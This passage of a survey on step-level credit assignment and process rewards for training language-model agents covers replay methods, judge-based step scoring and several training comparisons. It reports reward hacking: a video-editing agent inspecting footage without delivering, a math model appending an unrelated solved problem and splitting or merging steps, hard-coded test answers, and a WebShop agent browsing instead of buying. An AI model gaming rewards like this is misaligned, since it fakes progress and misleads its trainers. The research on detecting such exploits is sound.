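### Can a score find the right place to intervene?

A step score might still help a developer decide which step of a failed attempt to change. Zhang tested this on 30 failures, each with four candidate steps. For each failure, Zhang used a score to pick the step, then picked the alternative at that step with the most successes in the first bank. Zhang then used the second bank to measure how often that alternative succeeded.

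The second bank is necessary because the best of several noisy results is usually partly due to luck. If four alternatives each had a true success rate of 10% and were run 16 times each, the highest observed rate would average about 18%.

| How the step was chosen | Chosen alternative | Original action, rerun | Gain over the rerun, in points | Lead over the random step, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
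| Agent's lowest confidence | 10.2% | 1.7% | 8.54 (0.6 to 20.6) | 3.33 (−2.1 to 13.3) |
| Lowest implicit credit | 10.2% | 1.7% | 8.54 (0.6 to 20.6) | 3.33 (−2.1 to 13.3) |
| Lowest judge score | 10.4% | 5.4% | 5.00 (−0.2 to 13.5) | 3.54 (0.0 to 9.0) |
| At random | 6.9% | 3.8% | 3.13 (−1.7 to 11.7) | – |

The gain of 8.54 points shows that the chosen alternatives were better than the original actions. It doesn't show that the scores found the right steps, because the same procedure may also help at random steps. The lead over random steps is 3.33 points, but it could be anywhere from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 13. A developer who reported only the 8.54 points would credit the score for what replay did. The first two rows are also nearly the same experiment, since both scores chose the same step in 23 of the 30 failures.

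The benefit of choosing alternatives by their replay results is less certain than it first looked. In the original data, this rule beat the agent's default order by 7.5 points. On the same 30 failures, with fresh continuations and a much wider choice of steps, the difference was 0.8 points (−1.3 to 3.8). Because both the continuations and the steps changed, the cause of the drop is unclear.

### Letting the agent choose the alternative

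*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, June 2026) redraws a step's action from the agent's own distribution, lets the agent continue, and measures how much the failure rate changes. Because the replacement action comes from the agent, the method doesn't need a list of alternatives.

Redrawing a step also redraws everything after it. Suppose an attempt at the date parser failed because of a bad edit at step 4. The agent gets this edit right 70% of the time and can't repair a bad one later. Redrawing any of steps 1 to 4 gives 70% success, because the agent then makes the edit again, and redrawing step 5 or 6 gives 0%. The test run at step 1 thus shows as large an effect as the edit, even though the edit caused the failure. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero, the "point of commitment", which here is step 4.

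This rule picks the last step where the agent could still avoid the failure, and that step may come after the mistake. If the agent often notices the bad edit when it reruns the tests at step 6, redrawing step 6 also lets some attempts succeed, so the rule picks step 6.

Other failures require two mistakes. Shah built an artificial three-step task in which the outcome is bad only if the first two steps both go wrong, and the third has no effect. The published figures imply that each of the first two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so the failure rate falls from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the second lowers it to 0.30, an effect of 0.70. These effects add up to 1.61, although redrawing the whole trajectory lowers the failure rate by only 0.91.

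The Shapley value solves this by averaging a step's effect over both possibilities for the other step. Keeping the first mistake raises the failure rate from 0.09 to 0.30 if the second step is redrawn, and from 0.30 to 1 if the second mistake stays too:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.30-0.09)+(1-0.30)\big]=0.455$$

The second step has the same value. Shah's program estimated 0.44, 0.45 and about 0 for the three steps. The estimates totaled 0.909, close to the exact total of 0.91. In a second artificial task with one decisive step, the point-of-commitment rule found that step.

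This validation shows that the calculations recover planted effects. It used no language model or real tools, so it doesn't show how many runs a real agent would need or how accurate the results would be.

### Adding replayed values to training

ProVer, the method of Jung, Neelgund Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, uses a judge to choose what to replay, but not to set the reward. It appeared in September 2026 and works in three stages:

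1. A language-model judge compares a successful attempt with failed attempts at the same task. It proposes a segment of up to four steps that may explain the difference.
2. Replay restores the states before and after the segment, and the agent continues eight times from each. The segment's value is the success rate after it minus the success rate before it.
3. If the value is positive, training adds it to the GRPO advantage of every token the agent wrote in the segment. Otherwise the advantage stays the same.

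Suppose two of eight attempts at the date parser succeed. Jung and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, so a successful attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The judge proposes step 4 in one of these attempts. Replays from just before the step succeed 2 times in 8, and replays from just after it succeed 6 times in 8. The step's value is the difference between the two success rates, 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Adding this raises the step's advantage to 1.25, while the other steps keep 0.75.

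The table shows average success over ALFWorld, WebShop and SearchQA, a set of questions that the agent answers by searching a text collection.

| Training method | 2-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.07% | 60.12% |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as ProVer | 53.60% | 59.79% |
| Step scores directly from a judge | 54.26% | 62.28% |
| ProVer | 59.43% | 64.40% |

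ProVer improves on GRPO by 5.4 and 4.3 percentage points, which are relative gains of 9.91% and 7.12%. Extra attempts alone gave no gain. Replaying random segments didn't help the larger model either, with an average of 59.7% across three results. The reported variation comes from repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain.

On SearchQA, replay found a positive value for 62.5% of the judge's segments and 19.5% of the random ones. So the judge was much better than chance at finding useful segments, but more than a third of its proposals still failed the replay test. This is compatible with Zhang's unresolved result, because ProVer's judge looks for useful steps in successful attempts and can compare them with failures, whereas Zhang's scores were used to find a place to rescue a failed attempt.

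A positive value can still be noise. If a segment has no effect, the agent is equally likely to succeed when it continues from before or after the segment. When that chance is one half, eight continuations from each point give a positive difference 40% of the time. ProVer discards the negative differences that would balance these out, so such a segment gets an average bonus of about 0.10. An auditor who finds a bonus in a ProVer record should check both success counts and, if the step is important, run more continuations.

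### What replay costs

Zhang's two banks took 28 hours on an A100 graphics processor and produced 82 million tokens. That is about ten minutes and 477,000 tokens for each of the 172 steps, in a text game that is easy to restart.

ProVer limits the extra computation by replaying one segment per group of attempts, and only in groups where some attempts succeed but fewer than half. The 4-billion-parameter agent generated 2.4% to 16.8% more tokens with ProVer than with GRPO. Each training update took 10% longer on ALFWorld and 62% longer on SearchQA.

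Replaying steps takes more compute on software tasks. Li and colleagues replayed up to four steps per attempt, which raised training compute from 188 to 321 H100-hours. Given equal time on the same hardware, their agent still solved 41.7% of the repository problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.7% for ordinary GRPO.

Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, replay only a random subset of steps and predict the credit of the rest. A step's credit is

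$$\hat\Delta = d + \frac{S}{q}\,(D-d)$$

where $d$ is the predicted credit, $q$ is the probability of replaying the step, $S$ is 1 if replay happened and 0 otherwise, and $D$ is the observed difference between the original action and an alternative. If the prediction is 0.1 and the step has a 25% chance of replay, it usually keeps 0.1. If replay does happen and shows a difference of 1, the credit becomes 0.1 + 4 × 0.9 = 3.7. These credits are right on average, but no step can raise the chance of success by more than 1, so an auditor must not read 3.7 as the effect of that step.

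Meng and colleagues checked the method in an artificial task where a program could enumerate every future and compute the exact credit. The typical error was 0.116 with predictions alone and 0.067 with replay corrections. In training, 56.71% of HotpotQA questions had a correct answer and complete evidence, 4.19 percentage points above a baseline with the same access to replay. On MuSiQue, the gain was 3.86 points.

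### Choosing the alternatives

A replay contrast depends on the alternatives as much as on the step. In the date parser example, the original edit succeeded 10 times in 16 and the four alternatives succeeded 9, 7, 5 and 3 times. The contrast is 0.06 against the best alternative alone and 0.44 against the worst alone. If all four alternatives were the same repair with different variable names, the contrast would be about zero, even though the repair was essential.

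Meng and colleagues show that alternatives can also mislead training if the choice of alternative depends on the action being judged. Suppose a good action succeeds 80% of the time and a bad one 40%. If the good action is compared with an alternative that succeeds 90% of the time, and the bad action with one that succeeds 10% of the time, subtracting the alternative's success rate gives the good action −0.1 and the bad one +0.3, so training favours the bad action. They avoid this by choosing the alternative using only what the agent knew before it acted.

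An auditor needs the list of alternatives, the rule that produced them and the model that continued from each. Without these, the auditor can't tell whether a contrast of 0.25 means that the step was good or that the alternatives were poor.

### Restoring the state

Replay also assumes that the restored state matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this at 24 points in a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random. They made five copies from each snapshot, and the copies always agreed with each other. But they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

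The snapshot had left out the position in the random number stream that determined which tool calls would fail. With that position restored, all 24 cases matched. An auditor should therefore compare a restored copy with a continuation of the original run, not just with other copies. In this experiment, a fixed program took the actions and the final grade never changed, so the effect of such differences on a language-model agent is still unknown.

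Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Shah reports no measured rate of agreement between replays and original runs. Canale and Soulis check their replays and change an action only after every earlier observation exactly matches the original run.

Some actions can't be undone. The refunds and emails in *ReplayRCA* exist only in a simulation, and Shah excludes real tools with side effects. An auditor of an agent that sends real emails would have to replay its steps in a copy of the system, and the result would be only as reliable as the copy. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by having a language model judge hypothetical repairs, but the effect of a repair is then predicted rather than observed.

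### A step can matter without being correct

Replay measures the effect of a step on the result. This is different from whether the step was right.

A correct step may have no measurable effect. If the agent hadn't read the date parser's function at step 3, for example, it would have done so a moment later. An incorrect step can also get a large positive contrast, because replay relies on the same verifier as the outcome reward. Hard-coding the answers for two test dates would get one if the final tests used only those dates.

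The step that repairs a failure may not be the one that caused it. In the late-delivery example, a corrected email at step 43 and an order lookup at step 34 both raised the success rate. Canale and Soulis therefore credit an effective repair without claiming that it identifies the earliest cause.

*TrajEvolve* (2026) tests whether a successful attempt needed a given step. It deletes the step, replays the remaining actions as recorded, and labels the step necessary if the task now fails. In one attempt where the agent had to put a clean knife on a side table, this test marked two early steps and the "open" actions that depended on them as redundant. But opening those places may have been sensible if the agent was looking for the knife.

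For a coding agent, this deletion test would undervalue every step that gathers information. In the date parser example, deleting the search at step 2 would change nothing, because the recorded command at step 3 already contains the file's path. The agent got that path only from the search. To test a search fairly, the auditor must also remove its result from the agent's context and let the agent choose its next actions again.

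In Minesweeper, a move can get a negative contrast even when it was the best choice given what the agent knew. Suppose the agent opens the safest cell and hits a mine. Replay restores the hidden board as well as the visible one, so the same move loses in all 16 continuations, while a riskier cell that happened to be empty can still lead to a win. To judge the decision itself, the auditor would have to repeat the comparison over all the boards that fit the visible numbers.

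## Training comparisons on long agent tasks

Replay can show that a step mattered, but not that rewarding such steps produces a better agent. Testing that requires training copies of one model with different rewards and comparing them. HERALD's matched training runs provided this comparison for search questions, and the runs on deliberately flawed verifiers provided it for short explanations. In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues published a comparison on much longer tasks, in which an agent edits film trailers. They trained the same model with outcome rewards, with step rewards that have to cite stored records, and with a teacher that has the reference answer.

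### Four editing jobs

The tasks come from 49 films and their released trailers. Each covers a short stretch of a trailer and gives the agent one of four jobs:

- **Content Selection:** pick the shots that belong in the stretch from a pool of 21 to 36.
- **Narrative Sequencing:** put shuffled shots in order.
- **Rough Cut:** choose where each shot starts and ends.
- **Fine Cut:** keep the pictures as they are, choose the dialogue, music and transitions, and render the result.

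The 716 training tasks come from 43 films, and the 81 validation tasks come from the other six. The untrained model, Qwen3.5-9B, averages 15 to 22 turns on each of the first three jobs and 87 on Fine Cut.

Outcome scores run from 0 to 1. For Content Selection and Narrative Sequencing, a program compares the answer with the released trailer. The Rough Cut score combines a program's score (40%) with judgments by the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model alone scores Fine Cut, with the trailer for 40% of the score and without it for the other 60%. The scores are not success rates; an agent that selected every shot in the pool would average 0.478 on Content Selection.

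### The judge's rules

A second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scores each turn:

| Score | When the judge gives it |
|---|---|
| +1 | New, relevant information backed by an observation, a verified correction, or an edit that demonstrably advances the task |
| 0 | Routine file operations, or a repeated check that finds nothing new |
| −1 | An observed error, a false claim to have verified something, or persistent repetition of finished work |
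| Abstain | The evidence needed for a judgment is missing |

The judge never receives the agent's reasoning fields and gives no +1 for valid JSON alone. It has to name the records that support each score, and a program checks that those records exist and are no later than the turn being scored. A claim about a picture requires the picture itself. The judge cannot hear audio, so it has to abstain on any claim that depends on listening.

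Each turn gets three separate judgments, and the process reward is the average of the valid ones. Two scores of +1 and one abstention average 1. Counting the abstention as 0 would give 0.67. If all three judgments are abstentions, the turn keeps only its outcome advantage.

These rules automate much of a record audit, but the program can't check whether a cited record supports the score. The ban on citing later turns also leaves a gap. The judge reads ten turns at once, so turn 9 can influence its score for turn 3 even though it isn't allowed to cite turn 9. Judges of coding agents moved credit to different steps when they could see what came later, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their citation rule does not prevent this.

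### What the rewards did

Each training run lasted 50 updates. The table shows the results on the validation tasks, which every trained model attempted four times.

| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Turns per attempt | Attempts stopped by a budget limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 41.7 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 45.1 | 0.3% |
| With step rewards, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 82.4 | 44.1% |
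| With step rewards, weight decaying to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 56.9 | 6.2% |
| Teacher with reference answers | 0.277 | 0.162 | 41.1 | 1.5% |
| Teacher with suggestions for each turn | 0.044 | 0.000 | 11.8 | 0.0% |

With a fixed weight of 0.5, the step rewards made the agent worse than outcome rewards alone on every job except Fine Cut. The process reward rose throughout training, while the outcome reward fell after update 30. The agent learned to keep inspecting footage and often ran out of turns or context before it committed to a result. The untrained model took 15 turns to put a few shots in order, while the trained agent took 85.

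This could happen because training compares process rewards across attempts at the same turn number. Suppose that at turn 30, three of four attempts look at new frames and earn +1, while the fourth writes its answer file and gets 0 because the judge treats this as a routine file operation. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the fourth attempt's process term is −1.5, or −0.75 after weighting. The update then discourages the only attempt that was finishing the task, unless its outcome advantage is large enough to compensate.

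Every +1 in this example could pass a record audit, because the agent did look at new frames and the frames were relevant. But the agent can still hack the reward by accumulating these points without ever delivering the edit. An auditor of a training run should therefore plot the process reward against the outcome reward and count how many attempts finish.

### Letting the process weight decay

Zhao and colleagues' remedy was to phase the step rewards out. The weight stays at 0.5 through update 20 and then follows

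$$\lambda(u) = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{u-20}{10}\right)^3$$

until it reaches zero at update 30. At update 25 it is already down to 0.06. The last 20 updates use the outcome reward alone.

This run started from the fixed-weight run's checkpoint at update 20, so the two models had identical training up to that point. The change in weight therefore probably caused the difference between 0.334 and 0.447. But Zhao and colleagues chose the decay interval after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong. A developer with a new task would not know in advance when to start the decay.

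The lead over outcome-only training is smaller, at 0.034 points, and nearly nine-tenths of it comes from Fine Cut. On Content Selection and Rough Cut, outcome-only training did slightly better. The Fine Cut score depends entirely on a Gemini model, and another Gemini model produced the process rewards, so the agent may have partly learned preferences that the two models share.

There is also a reason to expect step rewards to help most on Fine Cut. In the untrained model's attempts, the process judge scored 16.7% of Fine Cut turns positive and 35.8% negative. In the other jobs, it scored between 43% and 55% positive and at most 12.4% negative. A model should learn less from outcome rewards when good and bad turns are mixed. This explanation relies on the same judge whose rewards the experiment was testing.

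Each result comes from a single training run. Making four attempts at each validation task reduces the noise from sampling, but it doesn't show how much a second training run would differ. The study also didn't include a run in which the judge could award credit without citing records, so it cannot show whether the citation rule helped.

### The teachers

The other two runs used self-distillation alone, with no outcome or process reward. The teacher was a frozen copy of the original model with extra material in its prompt.

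In one run, the extra material was a card with the reference answer, such as the correct shot order. For Fine Cut, the card was only a partial plan that left out details such as volume levels. The student ended at 0.277, slightly below where it had started. Its training signal was weak, with an average gradient about a third as large as in the outcome-only run. The 5% of turns where teacher and student disagreed most held 47.4% of the total disagreement but only 17.9% of the tokens, so averaging over all tokens may have diluted the teacher's signal.

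In the other run, the teacher's prompt included an action that Gemini 3.8 Flash suggested before each turn. The disagreement was about 15 times as large, and the student collapsed. Its reasoning fell from an average of 644 characters per turn to 59, and in more than a third of its attempts it never looked at an image. The teacher may have assigned low probability to the student's reasoning because it had little need to reason when it already had a suggested action. Zhao and colleagues did not test this or any other cause.

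The self-distillation runs had one attempt per task instead of eight, or about 800 attempts in total against 6,400 for the runs with rewards. This makes the comparison unfair to self-distillation. The comparison also doesn't test a teacher without extra material, so it can't show what the reference answers contributed.

### Hacking the step format

The video editor hacked its rewards by overdoing something useful. Models can also exploit the way a reward counts steps. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), originally titled *SPARK*, reports three such exploits found while training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics.

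Rahman and colleagues trained a process reward model without answer keys. The model writes a short check of each step, labels the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a verdict on the whole solution. To produce the training labels, a larger model checked every solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided each step's label. Training on these labels gave an F1 score of 65.7 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.2 for labels from a checker that had the correct answer. The researchers explain that a checker with the answer tends to approve flawed steps when the final answer is right and reject sound steps when it is wrong. The difference is modest, but it is a reason not to assume that an answer key makes a step judge more accurate.

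They then used the model as a reward in four ways:

| Reward | What the model learned to do | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| The final verdict, without format checks | Append an unrelated problem that it had solved | Format checks |
| 60% verdict, 40% share of steps marked correct | Split simple operations into many steps | Leaving out the share of correct steps |
| The verdict's advantage, applied only to steps whose label agrees with it | Write more and more steps | A step penalty |
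| 80% verdict, 20% step scores divided by the number of steps | Put the whole solution into one step | A step penalty |

In the first exploit, the model attempted the problem it was given and then added a different problem with a correct solution. The reward model judged the added problem and returned a perfect score. Training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates, while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. The fix required exactly one answer tag and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. This format check ensures that the reward model judges the assigned problem, but passing it doesn't earn credit for progress.

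The second exploit is to split correct steps into smaller ones, which raises the share of steps that are correct. If one of five steps is wrong, the share is 80%, which adds 0.32 to the reward. If the model splits the four correct steps into 19 and keeps the error in one, the share rises to 95% and adds 0.38, although the mathematics hasn't changed. On one problem, the model used 19 steps early in training and 39 later.

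The third reward is meant to avoid penalizing correct steps in failed solutions and to give no credit for wrong steps in successful ones. But the reward model performed poorly on long solutions and marked few of their steps as wrong, so the agent could write longer solutions and keep credit for nearly everything in an attempt with a positive verdict. With a step penalty, this reward gave the best results of the four, averaging 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone and 38.0% for training on the correct answers.

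The fourth reward had the opposite effect. A solution with ten correct steps earns 0.1 per step, while a solution written as a single correct step earns 1.0. Training subtracts the mean over all steps in the group. If the group contains only these two solutions, the mean is about 0.18, so each of the ten correct steps is below average and training discourages it.

These experiments involved no tools, but an agent that uses tools can also manipulate its step count. At step 4 of the date parser example, the agent edits the function and reruns the tests with one command. It could instead use two commands, or a separate command for each line of the function it rewrites. An auditor should check whether the number of steps per attempt drifts during training, and whether splitting or merging logged steps changes the total reward.

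### Process rewards only when every attempt fails

A developer can also limit the damage by using process rewards only where the outcome reward provides no training signal. VeriGate (Agrawal et al., May 2026) uses them only when every attempt at a problem fails, and otherwise trains with ordinary GRPO.

When they all fail, each step $j$ of attempt $i$ gets the sum of its own process score and all later ones:

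$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k \ge j} r_{i,k}$$

Adding each step's score to the scores of all later steps turns 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 into 1.9, 1.0 and 0.2. Subtracting the group's mean from these sums and dividing by its standard deviation gives the advantages. If a process reward model overrates all of the sums equally, the error therefore has no effect on the update.

The table gives the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on six mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the published scores.

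| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome only | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, a corrected outcome-only version | 26.6% |
| Process scores multiplied into one reward, no gate | 10.0% |
| Process scores multiplied into one reward, with the gate | 26.7% |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The gate made the largest difference. Without it, both kinds of process reward produced a worse model than outcome-only training did, but adding it made both better than outcome-only training. The step-level credit added another 1.1 points.

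Agrawal and colleagues describe the improvement over GRPO as about 20% for this model and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters. These figures are averages of relative gains. In percentage points, the gains are 3.0 and 1.6, and about two-thirds of the smaller model's gain comes from one benchmark, AMC. The lead over Dr. GRPO, which uses no process rewards, is only 1.2 points.

The gate opens often, because the smaller model still failed every attempt on 39.9% of the training problems after one pass through them. On these problems, no outcome signal can correct the process reward model. Extra steps also seem able to inflate the summed credit. If step scores are probabilities, five steps at 0.8 give the first step a credit of 4.0, and doing the same work in ten steps at the same score gives it 8.0. Subtracting the group's mean does not remove this advantage when other attempts in the group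 are shorter.

A separate check suggests that VeriGate's gated training at least avoided producing solutions that score well under only one process reward model. When the reward was the multiplied process scores, the model's solutions averaged 0.51 under the process reward model used in training and 0.03 under a different one. With VeriGate, they averaged 0.20 and 0.14. But less than 2% of the solutions were correct with either method, so the better scores did not come with more right answers. Agrawal and colleagues have not tested VeriGate on tasks with tools.

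### Large gains without citations

The strongest evidence against requiring citations comes from *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Its method, DM-PRM, uses a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. The model reads a log of the agent's actions and observations and answers one question about each step, whether it made progress towards completing the task. The output does not identify which observation the answer relied on.

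For a step with probability $p$, the credit is

$$c = \frac{p - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\ 0.1)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. Training adds a multiple of this credit to the ordinary advantage. The table shows the success rates of a 1.5-billion-parameter agent. GiGPO and GraphGPO are methods that derive step credit by comparing attempts that pass through the same state.

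| Training | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3% | 93.5% | 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0% | 93.6% | 75.9% |

On ALFWorld, the method improved on GRPO by 23.7 points in familiar rooms and 29.2 in new ones. The improvement appeared in all three training runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Agents trained with the method went to new places more often than they returned to old ones, while agents trained with GRPO or GiGPO mostly revisited old ones. The scoring cost less than $20 per run.

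Fan and colleagues also tried a reward that anyone could verify from the log. A step scored 0 if it was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 otherwise. After 60 updates, the agent trained on this rule succeeded in 11.4% of familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for GRPO alone and 72.1% for DM-PRM. The agent had learned to look around, check its inventory and examine objects, which all have an effect but don't advance the task. Each method was run only once, but the differences are large. A reward with perfectly traceable backing can therefore do harm if it measures the wrong thing, even when an untraceable reward that measures something useful works well.

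DM-PRM bases its scores on real observations and not on the agent's reasoning, but an auditor has no reference for checking a particular score. The log also shows whether the attempt succeeded, so the scores could simply repeat the outcome. Fan and colleagues found little sign of this on ALFWorld. The kind of action explained several times more of the variation in scores than the outcome did, and actions with no effect scored the same in successful and failed attempts. An auditor could test for this more directly by changing the last line of the log and scoring the steps again.

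On WebShop, the method initially taught the agent to browse instead of buying, just as the video editor had learned to inspect instead of delivering. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases score low, while its searches score high. For example, if a fairly good purchase scores 0.3, and all steps have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the purchase gets a credit of (0.3 − 0.5) / 0.2 = −1, and the agent learns to buy less. If purchases alone have a mean of 0.2, comparing this purchase only with other purchases, with the same standard deviation, gives it a credit of +0.5. Fan and colleagues used this second comparison for the WebShop results in the table.

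The problem was visible before any training in the average score of each kind of action in the first batch. A developer can run the same check on any process reward. If the actions that complete a task score below average, the reward is likely to teach the agent to delay them.

The experiments cover two benchmarks and one small agent. The decision model is closed, and Fan and colleagues don't know what its training data contained. ALFWorld has been public since 2020, so the decision model may have seen solutions to similar tasks.

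### The case for more attempts

Pu and colleagues, who object that step rewards pull the agent towards a proxy, trained agents on long tasks without them. Under the same limits on turns and context, their 14-billion-parameter agent completed 32.4% of AppWorld's standard test tasks before training and 83.2% after. A 9-billion-parameter coding agent trained with a similar recipe went from solving 31.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified to 47.9%.

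They retrained the AppWorld agent several times with one change each:

| Change | Effect on success, in points |
|---|---|
| Two updates from each batch of attempts instead of one | −17.4 |
| 8 attempts per task instead of 32 | −16.4 |
| No penalty for drifting from the original model | −7.0 |
| Leaving out the hardest tasks | −6.0 |
| Averaging the loss within each attempt first | −5.4 |
| Partial credit for passing some of the final tests | −1.8 |

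The partial credit in the last row is still an outcome reward because it scores the final result, so that row doesn't test process rewards. The results show that outcome rewards can be enough to train a strong agent, but no run used step scores, so they don't show whether step rewards would have improved it. Each change was also tested in only one run, and a drop of 1.8 points could be chance. The run with 8 attempts had smaller groups and a quarter of the data, so the 16.4-point difference can't be attributed to group size alone.

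The disagreement with Fan and colleagues may be largely about how many attempts a developer can run on each task. In the first batch of their ALFWorld training, all eight attempts failed on 9 of 16 tasks, and DM-PRM supplied a signal about progress where the outcome gave none. The untrained agent succeeded 7.6% of the time. If every task were equally hard, all eight attempts would fail on 53% of tasks ($0.924^8$), close to the observed 56%. With 32 attempts, all would fail on only 8%. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the true share would be higher, but outcomes would still provide a signal on many of the tasks where only DM-PRM did with eight attempts.

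Those extra attempts take a lot of compute. Pu and colleagues' AppWorld training used about 259,000 attempts, compared with about 19,000 in a DM-PRM run and 6,400 in each of Zhao and colleagues' runs with rewards. Both studies in which step rewards helped an agent used eight attempts per task, the setting in which outcome-only training is weakest. To settle the question, someone would have to train the same agent with and without step rewards, first at 32 attempts per task and then with equal total compute.
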